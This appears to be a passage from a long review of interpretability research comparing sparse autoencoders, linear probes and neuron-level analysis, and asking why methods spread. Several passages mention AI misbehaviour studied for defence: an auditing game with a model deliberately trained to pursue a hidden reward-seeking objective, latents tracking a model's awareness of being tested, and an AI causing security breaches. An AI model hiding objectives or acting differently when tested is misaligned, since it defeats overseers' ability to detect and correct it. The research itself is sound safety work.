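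| Deception | Little bearing | Damage | Little bearing |
| Absorption | Serious damage | Damage, as latents miss cases | A warning about inactive latents |
| Random networks | Damage to the evidence for it | Little bearing | A warning about readable labels |

Absorption and the missing rare concepts most weaken the hope for a complete list. Using such a list to rule out deception means assuming that a concept is absent when its latent is inactive. Both findings undermine that assumption, and would do so even if SAE probes had beaten every baseline.

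By 2025, linear probes were usually better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for detecting known concepts, and they took less compute. The evidence is strongest for probing, where two teams got the same result on very different sets of tasks, and weaker for unlearning. Better SAE training could narrow the gap, but a developer with labelled examples would still need a reason to spend the extra compute on an SAE.

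The experiments did much less to weaken the case for using SAEs in exploration, which can tolerate gaps and some misleading labels. However, these studies mostly found benefits for exploration while testing something else, and none measured how much faster or more often researchers make discoveries with an SAE than without one.

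## Methods dropped too early? Individual neurons, and sparse autoencoders after 2025

The disappointing tests of SAEs mostly concerned concepts that researchers could already name, but some people took them as a reason to abandon the method. A few years earlier, the field had largely stopped interpreting individual neurons and turned to SAEs. From late 2025, several teams returned to neurons and found them much easier to understand than the earlier work had suggested. Researchers weren't wrong to leave debate, which became useful again once language models could argue, but it is less clear that the evidence ever justified leaving neurons or SAEs.

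### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each layer. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed list of weights by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore study which inputs activate a neuron or what it adds to the stream, and early work concentrated on the inputs.

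The best-known discouraging example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, early researchers' test case, were easy to interpret. Results for language models were no better. In 2023, the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

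*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Single neurons activated on unrelated inputs, models seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. The superposition hypothesis appeared to explain why neurons were confusing, and it implied that researchers would have to untangle a network before they could study it.

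Some work on neurons continued. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Staff at their research organisation, Transluce, went on to study how neurons work together, and published first results in November 2025 and a conference paper in 2026.

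### Circuits as small as those from SAEs

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for one of its behaviours. Researchers had mostly built circuits from SAE latents because they assumed a circuit built from neurons would be too large to understand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", a model should give "does" a higher probability than "do".

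The team measured the gap between the model's score for the right verb and its score for the wrong one. It then kept the neurons in the circuit as they were and fixed all the others at their average values:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap with the whole model − gap with no neurons)

"No neurons" here means that every neuron stays at its average. Suppose the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 with no neurons and 3.65 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9, so the circuit reproduces most of the behaviour. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula for the model without the circuit. If the remaining neurons produce a gap of 0.85, the completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because the neurons outside it should have no effect.

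Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by comparing SAE latents with the entries of the MLP's output, each of which combines the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also chose neurons differently. The usual method estimates a neuron's influence by moving its value in small steps between two versions of a sentence, which takes several passes through the model and can be noisy. Their replacement, RelP, takes one pass and treats the model's operations as linear for the sentence in question. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect scores, and neuron circuits were as small and faithful as those built from SAE latents.

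SAEs had also lost their apparent advantage in probing once researchers strengthened the baseline. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. But subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and a small circuit may still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. A second experiment partly addressed that concern. Arora and colleagues asked the model to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons that handled the step from city to state, and could change the answer by steering them.

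### "Already clean"

Cammarata claimed much more broadly that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and earlier helped establish the view that the essay rejects. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, and presented the circuit as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

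Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with improvements that later networks had adopted to help their deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for mixed neurons in that network, because a shortage of neurons should have made the smallest versions mix the most. A language model has to store far more than an image classifier, so the result may not carry over.

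For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until closer inspection showed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The automated tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

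Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, and Cammarata has watched neurons develop this way, but it makes the 90% figure harder to test, because a researcher looking for a chain of associations can connect many pairs of topics. The 2023 rating that gave the median neuron a 0 also isn't directly comparable, because it was blind and covered a much simpler model.

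### Predicting a neuron from its description

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim in ways that depend less on human judgments of what belongs together. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every token, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron matters mainly when it is strongly active, which is also when the team could describe it best.

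Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. AI agents ran experiments and wrote a short description of each neuron, which the team evaluated in three ways:

- A second model used the description to decide whether the neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
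- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When these predictions replaced the real values, they repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that any such repair could achieve.
- Agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because even a vague description makes it easy to separate passages about Colorado from random text. Separating passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The new text is better evidence because the agents had to predict something outside the data. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated things, a more cautious position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

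### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at the outputs of neurons as well as the texts that activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher reading only the inputs would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts, and an automated description based on the texts that activate it didn't mention the name.

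Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third objection was partly right. Facts are distributed, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still follow how the model recalls it.

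The 1% supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated situations counts as clean here, although someone using it to detect discussions of the Bible would get false alarms from text about password cracking. The result also relies on the J-lens, a technique that translates a model's internal numbers into words by averaging how small changes to them affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions in this average are very noisy and corrupt the readout. An improved version of the J-lens discards many of these positions.

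In the more practical half of their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without training a detector. These neurons usually recognised harmful text better than a search by keyword or similarity, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Like SAEs, neurons are therefore weaker than trained classifiers where labels are available, but they need much less compute than SAEs because they don't require training a dictionary.

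### A smaller share of a larger number

The most detailed objection to Goodfire's sparsity result came at the end of November. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the rule from the companion paper to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families without separate experts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

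| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody could read 286,000 neurons to understand a single token, even if each had a clear description. However, the measure requires a model to preserve its predictions on all kinds of text, while an auditor usually wants to explain one behaviour. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. The fixed limit may also exaggerate the growth a little, because larger models start with lower loss and a 2.9% rise therefore allows them a smaller absolute increase in loss.

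The study also casts doubt on the figure of about 8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a simple clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. This result may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

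Another objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that clear descriptions based on ordinary documents could fail on jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post points out that the purpose of interpretability is to explain and predict surprising behaviour in new situations, and suggests checking whether an explanation tells a researcher more than reading the prompt would. Researchers found a similar problem in 2021, when the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the dataset. Goodfire's agents did write new text, but they wrote it to fit the descriptions, so it was unlikely to reveal an unexpected function.

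Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. One reason given is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers can read neurons directly but may still need SAEs or similar tools for the residual stream.

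### The start of another hype cycle

The return to neurons already has several signs of a hype cycle. The jump from 1.7% to roughly 90% is a striking first result, and inneratom-ai calls the essay "viral". The phrase "already clean" is stronger than a preliminary audit can support, although Cammarata qualifies it in the text.

The commercial stakes are large, and Goodfire benefits if customers believe they can understand their models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to understand security breaches that its AI had caused. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In November 2026, OpenAI's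 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Transluce among four outside groups that would evaluate its models and safeguards. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so all three groups with positive results on neurons have some connection to the market for this work.

These interests are a reason to wait for independent tests, but not to dismiss the findings. Before Goodfire's essay, Transluce had already claimed that neuron circuits can be small, and anyone can repeat the experiments on open models. Critics also responded much faster than they had to earlier methods. The study of 23 models appeared less than three weeks after the companion paper, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next by labelling neurons. Shone and Dunlap, who favour neurons, made the comparison with trained classifiers, which SAEs didn't get until enthusiasm for them was at its height.

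### SAEs after the negative results

SAEs remained in use after March 2025, mostly for problems in which researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. That month, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game. They had trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. The game resembles a real investigation more closely than the probing tests do, because the teams had no labels for the hidden objective. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the game doesn't show how much SAEs contributed.

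Movva, Peng and colleagues used SAEs outside AI safety, to generate hypotheses about collections of text. To study why people click on some headlines, for example, they trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description, such as "mentions being surprised", became a hypothesis to test. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives they tried. The DeepMind team had looked for a downstream task like this, where SAEs beat other methods, but had not found one.

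Google DeepMind didn't abandon SAEs either. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders that the company's language model interpretability team made for Gemma 3. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing activations. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced the site's work with DeepMind on the release in January. The release shows that deprioritizing SAEs left room for further work on them, but it doesn't prove that the tools are useful.

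Anthropic relied on SAEs more directly, including in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how such investigations usually go. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the latents that were most active. These latents often point to a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use the same latents as probes to monitor other conversations.

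Der and colleagues call SAEs "a valuable tool" for this work but also "unwieldy". Even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, and many respond to syntax or particular words irrelevant to safety. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to pick out the relevant latents, much as researchers do when they make a steering vector.

The team tried to reduce the clutter by averaging the activations over a whole message and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's top latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

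In a wider test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged version's latents to be the better description of a message 77% of the time. But they were worse for identifying a message among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because the ordinary latents often recorded exact words and phrases. Both tests compare one SAE with another, so they don't show whether either would help an auditor more than a language model that reads the conversation.

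### Testing for overcorrection

Two questions help show whether researchers overcorrected when they left a method: whether the negative evidence covered the uses they abandoned, and whether later work overturned their original reason for leaving. If they abandoned uses the evidence didn't cover, the reaction was too strong even given what people knew then. If later work overturned the reason for leaving, the field made a mistake, though perhaps a reasonable one. The answers can differ for different uses of the same method.

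| Use | Did the negative evidence cover it? | Did later work overturn the reason for leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a neuron from the inputs that activate it | Yes, in older or very small networks | Partly, with newer models and better tools |
| Tracing a model's computation through neurons | Only in a form that put neurons at a disadvantage | Yes, on a few simple tasks |
| Detecting known concepts with SAEs | Yes | No |
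| Listing all of a model's concepts with SAEs | Yes, through missing concepts and absorption | No |
| Exploring unexpected behaviour with SAEs | Hardly at all | There was little negative evidence to overturn |

There is a fairly strong case that researchers overcorrected on neurons. They had good evidence that the inputs to a neuron were often confusing, so looking for an alternative was sensible. But many also treated neurons as useless for tracing circuits, which nobody had tested fairly, and relied for years on results from a few networks while models changed. Work such as Transluce's descriptions limited the damage. The second answer is less secure than the first, because the 90% figure is preliminary and facts remain distributed over many neurons.

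Whether SAEs were dropped too early depends on which use of them people gave up. It was proportionate to move away from using SAEs to detect harmful intent, because two careful studies had tested them on that kind of task. It was also reasonable to lose confidence that they would produce a complete list of concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models. The reasons given include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models don't put into words, so the shift isn't itself evidence against the older aim.

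The claim that SAEs "don't work" goes further than the test results. agarriga disputes it, but admits that SAEs didn't help in their research. agarriga also missed the peak of enthusiasm in 2024, so wasn't disappointed afterward. They think the results on random networks are more a sign that automated descriptions are still poor than evidence against SAEs. Anthropic also traced many circuits with SAEs by keeping the reconstruction error as a separate term. These points support continuing to use SAEs for exploration.

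agarriga also argues that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand fully how it thinks, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. The return to neurons makes this harder to defend. If a model's own neurons are readable enough, researchers can trace its computation without a dictionary, and the two methods compete for the same work. Arora and colleagues found them equally good on one simple task, but neurons need no extra training. To justify their cost in audits, SAEs would have to reveal problems that neurons miss, perhaps in the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects superposition.

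## What spreads a method: demonstrations, laboratories, tools and fellowships

Researchers don't choose methods by test results alone. Linear probes date from 2016 and need very little compute, yet SAEs became the popular choice in 2024. Public demonstrations, the backing of large companies, free tools and short training programmes could each help explain this. Nobody has tested this experimentally, so the evidence comes from the order of events and comparisons between methods.

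### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet on May 21, 2024. Later that week, Anthropic opened an altered version of the model to the public. Anthropic had turned up one latent in the dictionary, which became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it.

When asked how to spend $10, the model in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reproduced a recipe in which the cook pours warm chocolate over the bridge, and noted that the model went offline after about 24 hours.

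Anthropic said it wanted people to see what interpretability research could do. It said nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further, and called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It also said the same technique could adjust latents related to deception or dangerous code, and that more research of this kind might make models safer.

It was an excellent demonstration because anyone could try it and see the point at once. It also supported the scientific claim that the latent affected the model's output and wasn't just active on certain texts, since turning it up changed what the model wrote. But a plain instruction can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge, and Anthropic didn't compare the two. AxBench made that kind of comparison eight months later on a different model, and prompting worked much better.

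The latent's name was also misleading, because most of the time it was active, the text had nothing to do with the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the demonstration but warns that naming a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly gives a false sense of security. The mistake is harmless for a bridge latent, but a developer who trusted a latent called "deception" could misread much of its activity.

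The demonstration drew attention. Within a week of the paper, the UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) explained it to neuroscientists and called the model's behaviour fascinating. The demonstration also led to at least one further experiment. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), examples like the bridge suggested a hypothesis about the uses of steering, which the company then tested on social biases.

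It is much harder to show that the demonstration led other researchers to adopt SAEs, because investment in them had already begun. Templeton and colleagues say that scaling up SAEs was already a major priority for their team before the paper came out. A demonstration also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to spread. Few people took up debate after its 2018 demonstration with images of digits, while linear probes spread without a famous demonstration.

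### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, first author of the 2023 review of RLHF's limits, had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper sixteen days before it appeared. Each gave the probability, *p*, that the paper would achieve a particular thing. By Casper's count it achieved three of the ten, and every prediction came out the way Casper had thought more likely. Casper nevertheless called the paper a disappointment, on the basis of this score:

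score = sum of (1 − *p*) for everything achieved − sum of *p* for everything not achieved

The score is the number of achievements minus the sum of Casper's ten probabilities, so a paper gains only 0.1 for achieving something Casper thought 90% likely and loses 0.4 for missing something Casper thought 40% likely. The total was −0.74, which means Casper expected about 3.74 achievements and counted 3. One more would have made the score positive, and the third was a judgement call, so the score is weak evidence of whether the paper fell short of Casper's expectations or exceeded them.

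Casper's stronger complaint was that the paper hadn't shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. Its examples were striking, but the team had found them by looking for things its SAEs could do. Casper wanted researchers to choose a list of changes to a model in advance, try to make them with SAEs, and compare the results with those from finetuning, ordinary steering and other techniques.

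A commenter asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that they lacked both a list fixed in advance and a baseline, but admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because SAEs need so much computing power before anyone can use them. AxBench and the unlearning study later made roughly this comparison, and SAEs did badly in both, which supported his criticism.

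Casper also began to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work mainly to improve its reputation. He cited broad claims, such as that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models, along with many promotional posts and a New York Times article timed to accompany the paper. These show that Anthropic wanted publicity, but they are little evidence of why its researchers did the work.

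Anthropic's defenders pointed out that the company had been open about the limits of its research. The paper acknowledged that its dictionary of features was incomplete, and Chris Olah, who led the research, told the Times that many challenges remained, although the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Other commenters thought it was valuable to learn whether SAEs work on a large model at all, since independent researchers could not test that themselves, though they could run some of the missing experiments. Some also welcomed the excitement because it attracts people to the field, or because a heavily promoted result attracts critics.

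### A false claim to two governments

Casper also argued that publicity about interpretability had misled policymakers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that AI models were no longer "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody could follow, because "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It used the claim to argue that open-source models were trustworthy and that advocates of safety rules were mistaken.

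If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on an advocacy site, describes what happened next. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, had both signed the statement. Carmack said he hadn't proofread it, and agreed that the claim was wrong but didn't much care about the issue. According to the site, there is no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record.

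The claim came before Golden Gate Claude, so the demonstration can't have prompted it. Anthropic's October 2023 dictionary for a one-layer model may have, but the firm that made the claim didn't say which advances it meant.

A commenter on Casper's post argued that the firm alone was to blame, since Anthropic had never said the problem was solved. Casper largely agreed, but thought researchers should ask where such a misconception comes from and write so that their claims are harder to misuse. Writing this way would help with careless readers, but it would probably have made little difference to a firm that wanted to argue against regulation and cited no particular result. The episode is good evidence that claims about interpretability can go far beyond what researchers believe, but it doesn't show that anyone took up SAEs because of it.

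### Support from AI companies

An influential endorsement of interpretability came after the first bad news about SAEs. In April 2025, a month after Smith and colleagues reported that SAE probes had performed worse than linear probes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the field's aim to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI might match a "country of geniuses" by 2026 or 2027.

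Amodei's essay credits SAEs with much of the field's progress. It says Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. It doesn't discuss the comparisons with linear probes. Much of Amodei's optimism, however, comes from newer results, including circuits that trace a model's steps and audits in which teams looked for a deliberately planted flaw. He also acknowledges a gap between knowing a model's concepts and making it safer.

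Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The date makes the goal easier to check, but success will still be hard to judge because the essay doesn't define reliable detection or list the problems that "most" refers to. It is also unclear whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year.

Amodei's essay soon reached business and policy readers. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quoted the 2027 goal and reported that Anthropic had joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cited the essay as evidence that "AI companies" project a wait of five to ten years, although Amodei had described this as a personal bet.

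He also appealed for recruits, particularly neuroscientists, saying that it was an ideal time to join the field and that much of the work needs little computing power. There are no figures on how many people took his advice. A company's endorsement can fail to attract anyone, as when OpenAI included debate in its plans in August 2022.

The evidence is much better where a company makes the decision itself or pays for the work. OpenAI adopted a method directly when it made InstructGPT its default model, as Google did when it put linear probes into Gemini. Paying people to work on a method can spread it almost as directly. Goodfire's *Fellowship Fall 25* invites engineers to move into interpretability, assigns them to research directions the company has chosen, and offers the best a route to a permanent job. Those directions include new ways to interpret models and training models to be interpretable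 from the start, so the programme doesn't tie its fellows to SAEs.

### A cheaper first experiment

In 2023, before researchers could use SAE latents to study a model, they had to record the model's activations, often billions of them, then train an SAE and adjust it until most of its latents were usable. They also needed software to display the texts that activated each latent.

Free tools remove most of these steps. A newcomer can download a dictionary such as Gemma Scope and use a software library to connect it to the matching model. A browser such as Neuronpedia shows the texts that activate each latent, usually with a short description, and lets the user turn latents up or down. For example, someone with an idea about how a model represents sarcasm can look for a relevant latent before writing any code.

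Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, records how quickly the tools have multiplied. In March 2025 the site released its code and 4 terabytes of data. It announced Matryoshka SAEs in April and a tool for tracing circuits in June. Its announcements in January 2026 included SAELens, a library for SAEs, and NNsight, a library for examining and altering a model's computations.

The March 2025 release came too late to explain the excitement of 2024. Gemma Scope is a better candidate. Later studies of harmful intent, unlearning, steering and feature absorption all used Google's Gemma models. Google staff, who would naturally use the company's models, ran some of these studies, but outside groups chose Gemma too. Gemma Scope's dictionaries therefore probably affected which models people studied. It is less certain that they also persuaded people to study SAEs, because many researchers already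 wanted such dictionaries when Google released them.

Neuronpedia began by making SAEs easy to explore but now also supports alternatives to them, which suggests that tools follow interest as well as create it. In June 2026, the site added a way to explore more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In July, it added the Jacobian lens, the readout technique that Shone and Dunlap used in their work on neurons.

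Comparing the methods gives some further evidence about cost.

| Method | Well-known demonstration | What a first experiment needs | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ChatGPT | Human ratings and reinforcement learning | Quickly, through companies |
| Debate | A game on images of digits, known within the field | Debaters who can argue, and judges | Slowly |
| CCS | None | An open model and unlabelled questions | In a brief rush |
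| Steering vectors | "Love" minus "Hate", known within the field | An open model and two prompts | Widely |
| SAEs | Golden Gate Claude | A trained dictionary, free to download since 2024 | In a rush, then more selectively |
| Linear probes | None | An open model and labelled examples | Widely but gradually |

All the methods in the table that take few resources to try found users, with or without a famous demonstration. Debate took more resources and spread slowly. RLHF did too, but companies could pay for it and sell the result. For researchers outside the large companies, then, low resource requirements seem to matter more than publicity. However, the table omits methods that required few resources but that nobody took up, and including them might make this pattern much weaker.

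### How many people are involved

Interpretability is a small field, so a few dozen recruits can change it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on applying simple tools such as probes and steering to concrete safety problems. The number of individuals may be higher, since a part-time worker counts as only a fraction of a full-time equivalent.

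The estimate is rough. The entry's list of people includes Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, who are unlikely to train probes full time. Its list of publications includes Anthropic's auditing game, in which the teams used SAEs, so the category isn't a count of people who have moved away from SAEs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the main report, says that it relies only on public information and mostly captures work ready to be written up as a paper. This approach favours interpretability over vaguer research and misses unpublished work inside companies.

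Other figures also suggest that the field is small. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that in early 2025 about a thousandth as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable. That guess comes from advocates who want far more spent on safety, but the field would still be small if the figure were ten times higher.

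Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pair them with experienced mentors for a short project. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentors from the public lists of four programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each with research themes and treated it as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. This is sensible, since mentors give up time for the projects they offer.

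Project themes are still too broad to track a single method. SPAR lists 137 projects for spring 2026 under labels such as "AI control" and "Mechanistic interpretability". One mechanistic interpretability project would look for directions in a model's activations that signal deception or power-seeking, and use them to stop harmful actions. This is representation engineering, which is related to steering vectors and doesn't require an SAE. The number of interpretability projects could therefore rise while the use of SAEs falls.

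The lists also show which projects mentors offer, but they don't record how many people apply for each one or what participants work on afterwards. Adding up the programmes' participants would count some people twice, because at least 13 fellows have gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp. To show that fellowships spread a method, researchers would need to record the methods used in each project over several years and follow the participants into later jobs.

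### What twelve weeks allow

The design of fellowship programmes suggests which methods they favour. MATS runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and selected participants can extend for 6 to 12 months in London. In 2024, MATS's *AI Interpretability* warned applicants to one mentor's stream that fewer than half would advance from the training phase to the research phase. Participants therefore need a result quickly, both to stay in the programme and to find a job. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* adds that most fellowship teams do experimental work, which rewards fast engineering.

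A method that is quicker to set up can offer a better chance of a publishable result, even if each experiment is less likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project lasts twelve weeks and each experiment takes two. A method with ready code takes two weeks to set up, which leaves time for five experiments. If each has a 30% chance of producing something worth writing up, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Another method takes eight weeks to set up, which leaves time for only two experiments. Even if each has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

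A sensible newcomer would choose the first method, although any single experiment with the second is more likely to work. The six-month extension would allow about 13 more experiments with either method, which would remove most of this difference. But people have to do well in the first 12 weeks to get the extension.

Computing requirements have a similar effect. A participant who can run an experiment on one machine overnight can correct a mistake the next day, while someone who needs a large cluster may have to wait for access. Steering vectors suit short projects much better than RLHF did in 2022, when it required dozens of contractors and a large language model.

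A clear metric helps a method spread because newcomers can use it to judge when a result is good enough to report. Reconstruction accuracy was an obvious target for short SAE projects, though it is a weak guide to usefulness. Success at debate is harder to measure because a better score might come from more truthful debaters or from a judge who is easier to fool.

Finally, a project needs a mentor. Experienced researchers are scarce, and each can supervise only a few people well, so their interests limit what newcomers can study. The most direct evidence for this is agarriga's account of how Nanda helped make SAEs popular. It is one researcher's recollection, but it identifies a person and a mechanism, which makes it more specific than the evidence for Golden Gate Claude's influence.

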